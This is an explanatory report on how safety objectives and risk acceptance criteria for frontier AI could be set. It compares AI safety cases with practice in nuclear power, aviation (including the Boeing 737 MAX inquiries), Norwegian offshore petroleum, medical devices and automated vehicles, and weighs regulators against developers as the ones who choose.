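# Who sets safety objectives for AI systems, and how reviewers should assess objectives that developers choose

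## What is a safety objective, and what does choosing one involve?

A safety objective is a requirement that defines when a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A nuclear regulator sets one when it caps the yearly chance that a power station kills a member of the public, as does an AI company when it promises to withhold any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In long-established hazardous industries, a public authority usually chooses the objective. But governments have left much of the choice to the companies that build frontier AI, the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

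At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the companies could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise but mean different things by "safe enough".

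### The objective within a safety case

Objectives often appear inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Nuclear, rail and petrochemical operators have written safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for a general-purpose AI system and divides it into four parts. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds, including the system, users, safeguards and time period it covers. The objectives are the requirements the system must meet. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence is the test results, expert judgements and records that support those claims.

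Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can send requests to through an API. The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk in that setting. Risk is unacceptable if the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per year. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside testers who attacked the system to find its faults. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built this way would be sound.

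Under this method, a system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and the argument has to end in a claim about outcomes. "We followed the standard" or "we ran the best available tests" is therefore not an acceptable objective. Because the objective determines what the developer has to prove, a developer who raised the limit from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ could turn a failing case into a passing one without changing the system or the evidence. The limit also applies to each system separately, so ten systems that were each just under 10⁻⁷ could have a combined yearly probability close to 10⁻⁶.

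It also matters when a developer sets an objective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the field of safety assurance, criticises work on frontier AI for mostly confining safety cases to the moment of deployment. In aerospace, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The criticism is about safety cases in general, but it also applies to objectives, because a developer who picks a limit after seeing the test results can pick one that the results satisfy. Koessler and colleagues likewise favour fixing limits in advance, because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

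### The forms an objective takes

Risk specialists use the term "risk acceptance criteria" for the conditions under which an organisation or regulator treats a risk as acceptable. One kind is a risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues define as a limit on estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Likelihood and severity can each be expressed as a number, a range or a word such as "likely" or "severe". A threshold may be one pair of values, such as a likelihood of 10⁻⁷ for 1,000 deaths, or several pairs, with lower likelihoods for deadlier events. Risk thresholds address harm directly and can put cyberattacks and pandemics on the same scale. However, they require risk estimates, and frontier AI has little incident data on which to base them.

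Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it, and risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. Between them, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so operators must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find the principle vague, but Feakins and colleagues see it as a way to avoid the problem that if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. ALARP solves this only in part, because if the harm really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk. Someone still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or fall back on the upper limit.

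An objective can also be comparative. Safety cases for self-driving cars commonly claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. A general-purpose model has no such obvious comparison, so its developer must choose a baseline before stating the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list four candidates in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*: human performance on a task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally sensible to measure, and easier to measure than absolute risk, but they distrust the competitor baseline because small increases that each look acceptable can add up across the industry. They note that an airline would struggle to persuade its regulator to relax safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. Koessler and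 colleagues want the added risk stated in absolute terms because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues define as levels of model capability at which further safety measures become necessary. Capability serves as a measurable proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues distinguish these from compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They would use training compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because it is so distant from actual harm. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier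 Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, largely agrees about compute and calls capability thresholds a compromise between what is easy to measure and what matters. It also describes an outcome-based variant, in which the developer names intolerable outcomes and tests whether its model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to them.

The last kind of objective is a purely qualitative statement, such as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk". Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on such statements and hope that later ones will be more specific and numerical. Capability thresholds often rest on qualitative terms too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use for help with biological weapons, captures the right concern but lacks the quantitative definition needed to enforce it consistently.

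Applying each form of objective to the same system shows how much depends on the form. Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the general public through an API (all figures here are invented). The developer estimates a yearly probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷ that the model will cause an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A cheap filter, not yet installed, would halve that probability. The estimate was 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the developer's previous model and is 6 × 10⁻⁷ for a rival's model already on the market. In tests, the new model helps trained biologists with some steps of making a dangerous pathogen but cannot take a novice through the whole process.

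| Form | Objective | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Yearly probability below 10⁻⁷ | Fails, and would still fail with the filter |
| Two limits with ALARP | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁶, no further action below 10⁻⁸, ALARP between | Fails now; passes with the filter if no other proportionate measure remains |
| Comparison with the rival's model | No greater risk | Passes |
| Comparison with the previous model | No greater risk | Fails now; passes with the filter |
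| Capability threshold | Cannot guide a novice through every step | Passes |
| Qualitative statement | No unacceptable risk | Depends on who is judging |

A developer that can choose among these forms could choose the one that gives the verdict it wants. The verdicts in the numerical rows are also less certain than they look. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true value lies between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, a range that includes both the single limit and the upper ALARP limit. Because of doubts like these, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the invented example, the two kinds of threshold lead to different verdicts, so either the capability threshold is too lenient for the risk the developer says it accepts, or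 the risk estimate is wrong.

### Four choices in one

Setting a safety objective means choosing which harms count, how much risk to accept, which proxy to measure, and what happens if the limit is crossed.

Choosing a safety objective involves deciding which harms to count. The objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues counts events with at least 1,000 deaths. It would exclude an attack that wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars but killed nobody, and a thousand deaths spread over a thousand separate incidents. Yet their general definition of catastrophic risk includes economic damage on that scale, as well as serious disruption of the social and political order. Feakins and colleagues ask whether wrongly specifying a model's goals becomes a hazardous event only once the model could cause billions of dollars of damage, or once a certain number of deaths is foreseeable, and who decides.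 Developers also have to choose the time and place an objective covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month window would suit the business cycle, but point out that it could miss biological weapons, which may take several years to develop.

When people talk about an objective, they usually mean the part that sets how much risk is accepted. Precedent leaves a wide range to choose from. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable limits for an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year across industries and jurisdictions. The limit also depends on which harms it covers. A limit on biological attacks alone should be stricter than a limit on all causes of mass death, because biological attacks are only a fraction of the total risk.

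The proxy is easy to overlook because it may not appear in the objective. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is a limit on deaths. Capabilities come up only in the argument that the objective is met, which relies on the model staying below certain red lines. A developer could keep a demanding objective but weaken it in practice by setting lenient red lines. Even well-chosen red lines leave out factors that affect the risk, such as how many malicious people want to use the model and how well prepared society is.

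Choosing a safety objective also means deciding what happens if the limit is crossed. The developer might have to stop, or to add safeguards and assess the system again. Koessler and colleagues also mention a duty to commission extra tests, or to notify the board or the regulator, either of which might hold a veto. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some companies halt release or development at a capability threshold, while others require particular safeguards before work continues, so two companies with identically worded thresholds may respond very differently.

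Different parties can make the four choices. A legislature could define the harms and leave the number to a regulator. Koessler and colleagues describe another split, in which the regulator mandates a risk threshold and companies set capability thresholds meant to keep them within it. Saying that "the developer sets its own objective" is therefore imprecise unless it is clear which of the four choices the developer has made.

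### Who does what

The developer designs and trains the system and normally writes the safety case. The regulator is a public body with legal authority over the developer. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, turn broad duties into detailed requirements that companies can follow whether or not the law requires it. For example, ISO 26262 defines levels of safety integrity for vehicles. Feakins and colleagues find nothing comparable for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues say standards bodies should help work out how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms.

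A reviewer is someone who checks the developer's safety claims but did not write them. The reviewer may be an internal team, an outside auditor or the regulator. The final decision-maker, who then says yes or no, may be the company's senior management or board, or a regulator that grants licences. In some industries the regulator both reviews and decides. Where a company regulates itself, its own staff may fill every role.

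Safety engineers use the term "risk owner" or duty holder for whoever decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. According to Feakins and colleagues, the duty holder accepts the remaining risk in a given case, but regulators, users and developers all help set the limit on how much of it to tolerate. Final decision-makers may understand less of the safety case than the people who wrote it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions to test their understanding, such as which claims could be removed from the safety case without changing the decision, and what would follow if the technical team had not properly understood a risk that the decision-maker accepted on its word.

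Buhl and colleagues write that regulators typically set safety objectives where regulation exists, but that developers may select them, in which case reviewers should assess the choice. They give no method for doing so, though they do explain how to review the rest of the safety case. Reviewers should check whether the scope rests on reasonable assumptions, whether the smaller claims imply the objective, and whether the evidence is relevant and strong, and they should rerun some of the tests. Developers must also justify their capability thresholds, which gives reviewers some basis for assessing the choice of proxy. But reviewers get no guidance on how to assess which harms the developer counts or how much risk it accepts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk passes from acceptable to intolerable, so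 reviewers can't rely on established practice either.

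## Who chooses safety objectives in other hazardous industries?

British nuclear regulators decide how much risk a power station may impose on the public, whereas Norwegian oil companies mostly set their own limits. Other industries fall between these two. The same party rarely makes all four choices that go into an objective.

| Industry | Harms that count | Risk accepted | Proxy | After a breach |
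|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear power | Regulator | Regulator sets two limits; operator argues its case between them | Operator, subject to review | Regulator can refuse permission to operate |
| US nuclear power | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator decides case by case |
| US civil aviation | Regulator defines classes of severity; manufacturer assigns failures to them | Regulator | Manufacturer, subject to review | Regulator can refuse to certify the design |
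| Norwegian offshore petroleum | Regulator | Mostly the operator | Mostly the operator | Operator must reduce the risk, whatever the cost |
| Medical devices in the EU | Manufacturer, within a broad legal definition | Manufacturer, subject to review | Manufacturer | Reviewing body can refuse a certificate |
| UK automated vehicles | Parliament | Parliament sets the comparison; ministers add detail | Ministers and manufacturers | Government can suspend or withdraw authorisation |

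### Regulators that set the numbers

In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death above 10⁻⁴ for a member of the public is unacceptable and a risk below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues report. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) gives the same two figures for the offshore industry, and an upper limit of 10⁻³ for workers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator, first published its reasoning in 1988, at the request of a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor. The HSE set the limit for workers near the risk in the most dangerous established trades, and the limit for the public at a tenth of the workers' limit.

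The two public limits differ by a factor of 100. Operators have considerable influence over where in that range a plant's risk falls, because they propose which further measures ALARP requires, though inspectors can disagree.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held workshops on safety goals in 1981, invited comments on a draft in 1982, began a trial of a revised version in 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986. The public could object to the level of risk before it became policy, although the commissioners made the choice.

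The NRC based its goals on the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans then had a chance of roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year of dying in an accident, so the first limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Deaths at that rate are too rare to observe, so NRC staff use the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core as a proxy, with a benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year.

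The goals guide the NRC's decisions, but a plant does not lose its licence for missing one. Knochenhauer and colleagues found that some other countries had written numerical criteria into law, while in others the regulator or even the plant's operator had set them. Most likewise treated the criteria as indicators and expected no regulatory action when an operating plant missed one, though they were stricter with new plants. One reason for the leniency was that risk estimates tended to rise as analysts added more detail and more kinds of accident to their models, so a plant could miss a criterion without having become more dangerous.

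A regulator can also control how risk is measured. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a 2009 review of the rules for land around hazardous plants, describes two ways to do this. In Britain, the HSE calculated the risk itself from information that the company and the local authority supplied. In the Netherlands, companies did the calculation, but from 2008 they all had to use the same software. This made results comparable, but the Dutch method used generic failure rates, so a company that installed extra safety equipment got the same score as one that had not.

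Aviation regulators set a probability limit for each class of failure. In the United States, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This figure comes from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, while the binding rule has traditionally required only that such failures be "extremely improbable".

Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. They acknowledged that they had chosen 100 for convenience, so the 10⁻⁹ figure is partly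 a judgement about society's tolerance for crashes and partly a rule of thumb for engineers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Although the numbers were fixed, the manufacturer still proposed which class a failure belonged to. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people (Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019), several official inquiries examined Boeing's classification of one function on the aircraft.

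The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

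Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The maximum allowed probability per flight hour was about 10⁻⁵ for a "major" failure, 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement and counter it within seconds. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the function would have had to be 10,000 times more reliable, and a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger the failure would have been unacceptable.

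The classification also affected how closely Boeing examined the design. According to the Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's final report on the Lion Air crash (2019), only the two more severe classes required detailed analyses of how individual faults could combine to cause the failure. Boeing therefore did not have to do those analyses for MCAS, although they might have shown that the classification was wrong.

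*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examined how Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. In a simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed the pilots' response. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On a real aircraft, the same fault would also trigger a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews of both accident flights faced several warnings at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

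Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees per activation, but kept the classification. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing considered this no worse than a single activation because it expected the pilots to correct it each time. On the Lion Air flight, the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

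The inquiries found that the FAA could not properly check the classification. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, and not everyone who needed information about the later changes had received it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

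Boeing had evidence against its assumption but did not pass it on to the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, according to the final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that a better-informed FAA would probably have examined this new use of the stabiliser more closely. It is not certain that the FAA would then have insisted on a different class.

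In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain safety findings on critical features until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people would behave.

### Norwegian offshore petroleum

Norway's regulator tells oil companies which harms they must set limits for, but lets them choose most of the limits. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020), in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria"), trace this arrangement to dissatisfaction with detailed rules. Until 1980, several authorities wrote their own requirements for offshore installations, and some of these contradicted each other. Enforcing them took extensive inspections, and responsibility for safety seemed to have passed partly from the companies to the state. In 1980 the floating accommodation platform Alexander Kielland capsized, killing 123 people. Reforms followed in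 1985, replacing many detailed rules with goals and making clear that the companies were responsible for meeting them.

The reforms relied on a principle Norwegians call internal control. Each company must run a documented management system that ensures it meets the requirements, and must be able to prove that it does. The regulator supervises that system instead of prescribing each technical solution. Since 1991, companies have also had to set acceptance criteria for risk and show by analysis that they meet them.

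Section 9 of the current management regulations requires criteria for four kinds of harm:

- harm to people on the installation, including groups with especially high exposure
- loss of the main safety functions, such as escape routes and the structures that bear the platform's weight
- acute pollution
- harm to third parties.

The regulator itself sets the probability limits for the main safety functions. It first did so in 1981, when it asked for a yearly probability below 10⁻⁴ for each of nine types of accident and below 10⁻³ for all of them together. In the UK, the HSE says the yearly chance of losing the refuge where workers shelter during an accident should be no more than about 10⁻³. The two regulators chose similar limits for functions that keep people alive in an emergency, though they define those functions differently.

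Companies choose the rest. Knochenhauer and colleagues give examples from Norwegian operators. One criterion was fewer than 10 deaths per 100 million hours of exposure for the average worker, and fewer than 25 for especially exposed groups. Another was a yearly risk of death of no more than 10⁻⁵ for the most exposed member of the public. For someone who spends 3,000 hours a year on a platform, the average-worker limit comes to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is below the HSE's upper limit of 10⁻³ for workers. A company's stated limit can therefore be stricter than a regulator's.

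In practice, though, a limit makes no difference to a design that was never likely to exceed it. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, now called Havtil, commissioned Abrahamsen and colleagues to study whether the criteria worked as intended. They reported that operators often set limits on risk to personnel so generous that calculated risks never exceeded them. They found few or no examples of operators tightening their criteria over time, even though the regulations call for continuous improvement. Many risk analyses only confirmed what everyone already knew, that the installation met its criteria, and some arrived after the engineers had made the important decisions.

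The regulator's own 10⁻⁴ limit had more effect. It influenced design more than any other numerical criterion, though less than established codes and standards did. When colleagues wanted to save money during construction, safety engineers also cited the limit, warning that a less robust design might later fail the explosion analysis.

This suggests that the regulator's limit did more for safety than the companies' own, but the evidence is limited. Abrahamsen and colleagues drew largely on their own experience as researchers and consultants, and did not count how often a criterion had changed a design. Abrahamsen and Aven had also published an argument against industry-set criteria in 2012, so they were not neutral. The regulator's limit also covers different things from the companies' limits, which may explain part of its effect.

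The 10⁻⁴ limit had problems too. People in the industry disagreed about what counted as a main safety function and had not settled how to interpret the probability. Calculated risk could also be a poor guide to real risk. The standard calculation treated each extra shut-off valve as another place for a leak, which raised the calculated risk. But extra valves could also prevent some leaks by making maintenance simpler, and the calculation mostly left out this benefit.

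Abrahamsen and colleagues concluded that numerical upper limits suit only activities that engineers understand fairly well. For new technology with large uncertainties, they preferred broader qualitative judgement and designs that could withstand surprises. On this view, a numerical limit would be a weak basis for decisions about frontier AI, whoever chose it.

They set out three ways to change the rules but did not recommend any of them. Vinnem (2021) added a fourth, stricter option in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransekriterier for risiko?* ("Should the Petroleum Safety Authority change its requirements for risk tolerance criteria?"). Vinnem's firm, Preventor, produced that report on its own initiative, according to Havtil's *Use of risk acceptance criteria*. Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) then compared all four options for the regulator in *Risikoakseptkriterier*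 ("Risk acceptance criteria").

| Approach | What the regulator would do | What companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| General duties only | Set goals for risk management, with no numerical criteria | Set criteria if they find them useful |
| Intermediate | Set some criteria | Meet those, and add others if they wish |
| Current system, improved | Set some criteria and require companies to set others | Set criteria and justify their form and level |
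| Current system, stricter | Also say what level the companies' criteria should be at | Submit criteria for approval and tighten them over time |

The third approach would be only a modest change, but it would fill an obvious gap by requiring a company to explain why it had chosen a particular limit. The fourth would press the company to choose a demanding limit. An operator needs official approval for its development plan before it can develop a field. Vinnem proposed that the plan include the operator's criteria, so an operator that proposed lenient ones would risk having the whole project rejected. Criteria could then differ between projects, even within one company.

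Under the first two approaches, companies could keep their existing criteria voluntarily, so removing the duty might change little. Abrahamsen and colleagues also warned that if the regulator set only some of the criteria, companies might concentrate on the risks those criteria cover and neglect others.

Havtil said in its summary of the 2023 comparison that every approach had advantages and drawbacks, and it used the comparison as a basis for further work. Its staff have described risk acceptance criteria as one tool among several. In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, a talk based on the first two reports, Ersdal called them "a method, not a goal". Heide's March 2024 talk on revising the industry's risk assessment standard, *Revidert NORSOK Z-013 Risiko- og beredskapsvurdering*, again described rules that set the level of safety and let companies choose how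 to reach it.

Aven and colleagues discuss a criterion that would not require a number. A company would argue that its risk was no higher than the level already established in the industry, taking account of uncertainty and how well the installation could cope with surprises. This would stop a company from falling behind its peers on safety, but current industry practice would then determine how much risk was acceptable. The regulator would need some other way to make the whole industry safer.

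### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices also set their own acceptance criteria, but for many devices an outside body reviews those criteria before the product goes on sale. The international standard ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer's top management to write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer then sets criteria for each device and compares the estimated risks with them. The standard sets no limits on risk, so two makers of similar insulin pumps could choose different ones. The policy must, however, take into account the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders.

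A device can sometimes be sold even if one of its risks fails the criteria. If the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce the risk further, it may gather evidence that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. This makes sense for a device that could save a dying patient, but it lets a manufacturer that has already judged a risk unacceptable under the criteria go on to judge whether the benefits justify it.

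In the European Union, manufacturers may certify most of the lowest-risk medical devices themselves. For all other devices, organisations called notified bodies check the manufacturer's work. National authorities designate the notified bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. A notified body can refuse a certificate if it finds the manufacturer's risk management inadequate.

The notified body can judge a device against EU law as well as the manufacturer's own criteria. The law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 included annexes warning that the standard gave manufacturers more discretion than the law did. Under the law, for example, a manufacturer could not ignore risks it considered negligible or stop reducing a risk because of the cost. A device could therefore meet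 all of its manufacturer's criteria without meeting the legal requirement.

### Automated vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard in words. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. A car could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

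Parliament chose the comparison but didn't specify how to measure it. Somebody still has to decide whether to count deaths, injuries or all collisions, and how much evidence a manufacturer needs. A vehicle might cause fewer deaths than careful drivers but more minor crashes. The Act requires ministers to consult representatives of industry, road users and road safety groups on the statement, and to lay it before Parliament. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and at that point it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

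Rail regulators had used comparisons long before that. Knochenhauer and colleagues describe a French principle that a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one. The supplier may accept more of one risk in return for less of another. Existing railways have accident records to compare against, whereas records of human driving rarely separate careful drivers from the rest.

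UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping, originally in slow motorway traffic. It requires the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid, and its guidance models how such a driver would respond when, for example, another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Regulators chose both the careful driver as the standard and the model used to represent that driver. This method works for a few well-defined manoeuvres, but would be hard to extend to everything that can happen on a city street.

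Negotiators drafted a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies more on the manufacturer, which would have to present a safety case and show that it has a sound system for managing safety. An approval authority would assess both.

The United States leaves still more to manufacturers. At the end of 2025, there was no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle had to drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the existing federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and crash protection. Some states also require permits for testing or commercial service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The manufacturer therefore decides what is safe enough before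 launch, and the federal regulator can usually intervene only once the vehicles are on the road.

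## What are the arguments for leaving the choice to regulators or to developers?

People debating who should set safety objectives often confuse how much risk to accept with how to stay within that limit. A developer may be the best judge of how to meet a limit but not of what the limit should be.

### Who gains and who pays

One argument against letting companies choose the accepted risk comes from Norway's offshore system, where operators write most of their own risk limits. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examined that duty using expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty. Under the theory, a decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Abrahamsen and Aven concluded that limits written by industry would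 not in general serve society as a whole, and that if a country uses such limits at all, the authorities should write them.

In an example with invented figures, a developer is deciding whether to release a system that might cause a $100 billion disaster. Releasing it earns the firm $1 billion whether or not the disaster happens. If it does happen, the firm pays 5% of the damage, or $5 billion, and other people bear the rest. If everyone values gains and losses at their average money value, the firm expects to profit as long as the probability of disaster times $5 billion is less than $1 billion, so it accepts any probability below 20%.

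Society gains more than the firm, because customers get benefits worth more than they pay. Suppose society's total gain, including the firm's profit, is $3 billion. Society also bears the whole $100 billion loss, so it should accept a probability of that loss no higher than 3%. At a probability of 10%, the firm would expect to make $500 million from the release, while society would expect to lose $7 billion.

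Making the firm pay for all the damage would not solve the problem, because the firm would then be stricter than society. It would bear the whole loss but receive only a third of the gain, so it would accept at most a 1% probability of damage. At 2%, it would hold back a system that would leave society $1 billion better off on average.

| Who decides | Gain | Loss borne in a disaster | Highest acceptable probability |
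|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that pays 5% of the damage | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| Firm that pays for all the damage | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Society | $3 billion | $100 billion | 3% |

In general, if society gains G by going ahead and loses L in a disaster, its limit on the probability of disaster is p = G/L. A firm that receives a share g of the gain and bears a share k of the loss has a limit of p × g/k. The two limits match only if g equals k, so in this example the firm would have to pay a third of the damage.

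A legislature could therefore try to correct the firm's choice through liability law instead of setting the limit itself. But a firm cannot pay more than it is worth. If the firm in the example were worth $10 billion, it would accept a probability of 10% however much it legally owed. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no courts to order compensation and nobody left to receive it.

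The example also assumes that losses matter only in proportion to their size. If society counts a $100 billion loss as twice that amount, because it would overwhelm hospitals or governments, its limit falls to 1.5%.

Society can't set a limit directly, however, and the regulator that acts for it has its own interests. Officials get blamed for disasters but get little credit for the useful products they allow. A regulator that took account of only a tenth of society's gain would accept a probability of just 0.3%. Regulators can also be too lenient if officials hope for jobs in the industry or adopt the industry's view of its problems, which economists call regulatory capture.

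In the example, being too lenient can do more damage than being too cautious. An over-cautious regulator can at most forgo the $3 billion gain, whereas a firm that goes ahead when the probability of disaster is just under 20% costs society an expected $17 billion. This conclusion depends on the disaster being much larger than the benefit. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure major diseases would put the loss from excessive caution far higher.

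### Whose values count

Any limit on risk involves value judgements. Koessler and colleagues list several, including how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations and the environment, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. The Dutch nuclear authority, for example, chose to be especially strict about large accidents. Its limit is a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵ for an accident that kills 10 people, 10⁻⁷ for 100 and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A regulator that cared only about the average number of deaths would have allowed 10⁻⁶ for 100. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, which reflects a concern for fairness as well as for the total number of lives.

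Technical expertise does not settle such questions, and most people at risk from a frontier system have not agreed to that risk. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency lists, as one consideration behind acceptance criteria, that industry should not significantly increase people's everyday risks without their personal consent. Billions of people can't each give consent, so the usual substitute is a decision by a public authority that they can hold to account through elections and courts. A company answers mainly to its owners. Koessler and colleagues therefore call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They also say that regulators have better incentives than companies, but the work they cite in support, by Abrahamsen and Aven, is about oil platforms.

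Regulators may not represent the people at risk well. Voters elect legislators but not the staff of a nuclear or aviation authority, which suggests that the legislature has a stronger claim to decide than the agency. Most of the people a frontier model could harm also live outside the country that regulates its developer, so a voter in Kenya, for example, has no more say over an American agency than over an American company.

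Regulators don't always make these value judgements for themselves, either. Koessler and colleagues found that most appeared to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators did weigh them, but took their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measured the benefits by company revenue. For AI, measuring benefits by revenue would miss some of them, such as advances in basic science.

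The legitimacy argument for leaving the choice to regulators is strongest when the regulator consults the public and explains its choice, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its safety goals. A developer could also consult the public, but nobody outside the company could make it act on the result. Postponing the choice does not avoid the value judgements involved, because companies already make them implicitly when they develop and release models, as Koessler and colleagues point out.

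### Consistency between firms

People cannot choose which developer exposes them to a catastrophic risk, so it seems unfair for their protection to depend on which one does. If each developer sets its own limit on that risk, the limits will probably differ, and competition may favour the most lenient. A regulator with authority over all developers can hold them to the same limit.

Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about different kinds of risk within one company. If a company measures cyberattacks and biological attacks on the same scale, it is less likely to spend heavily on one while neglecting the other. They add that good risk estimates could achieve this even without a limit. They also worry about companies that take into account the risks they expect from competitors' future systems, because each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

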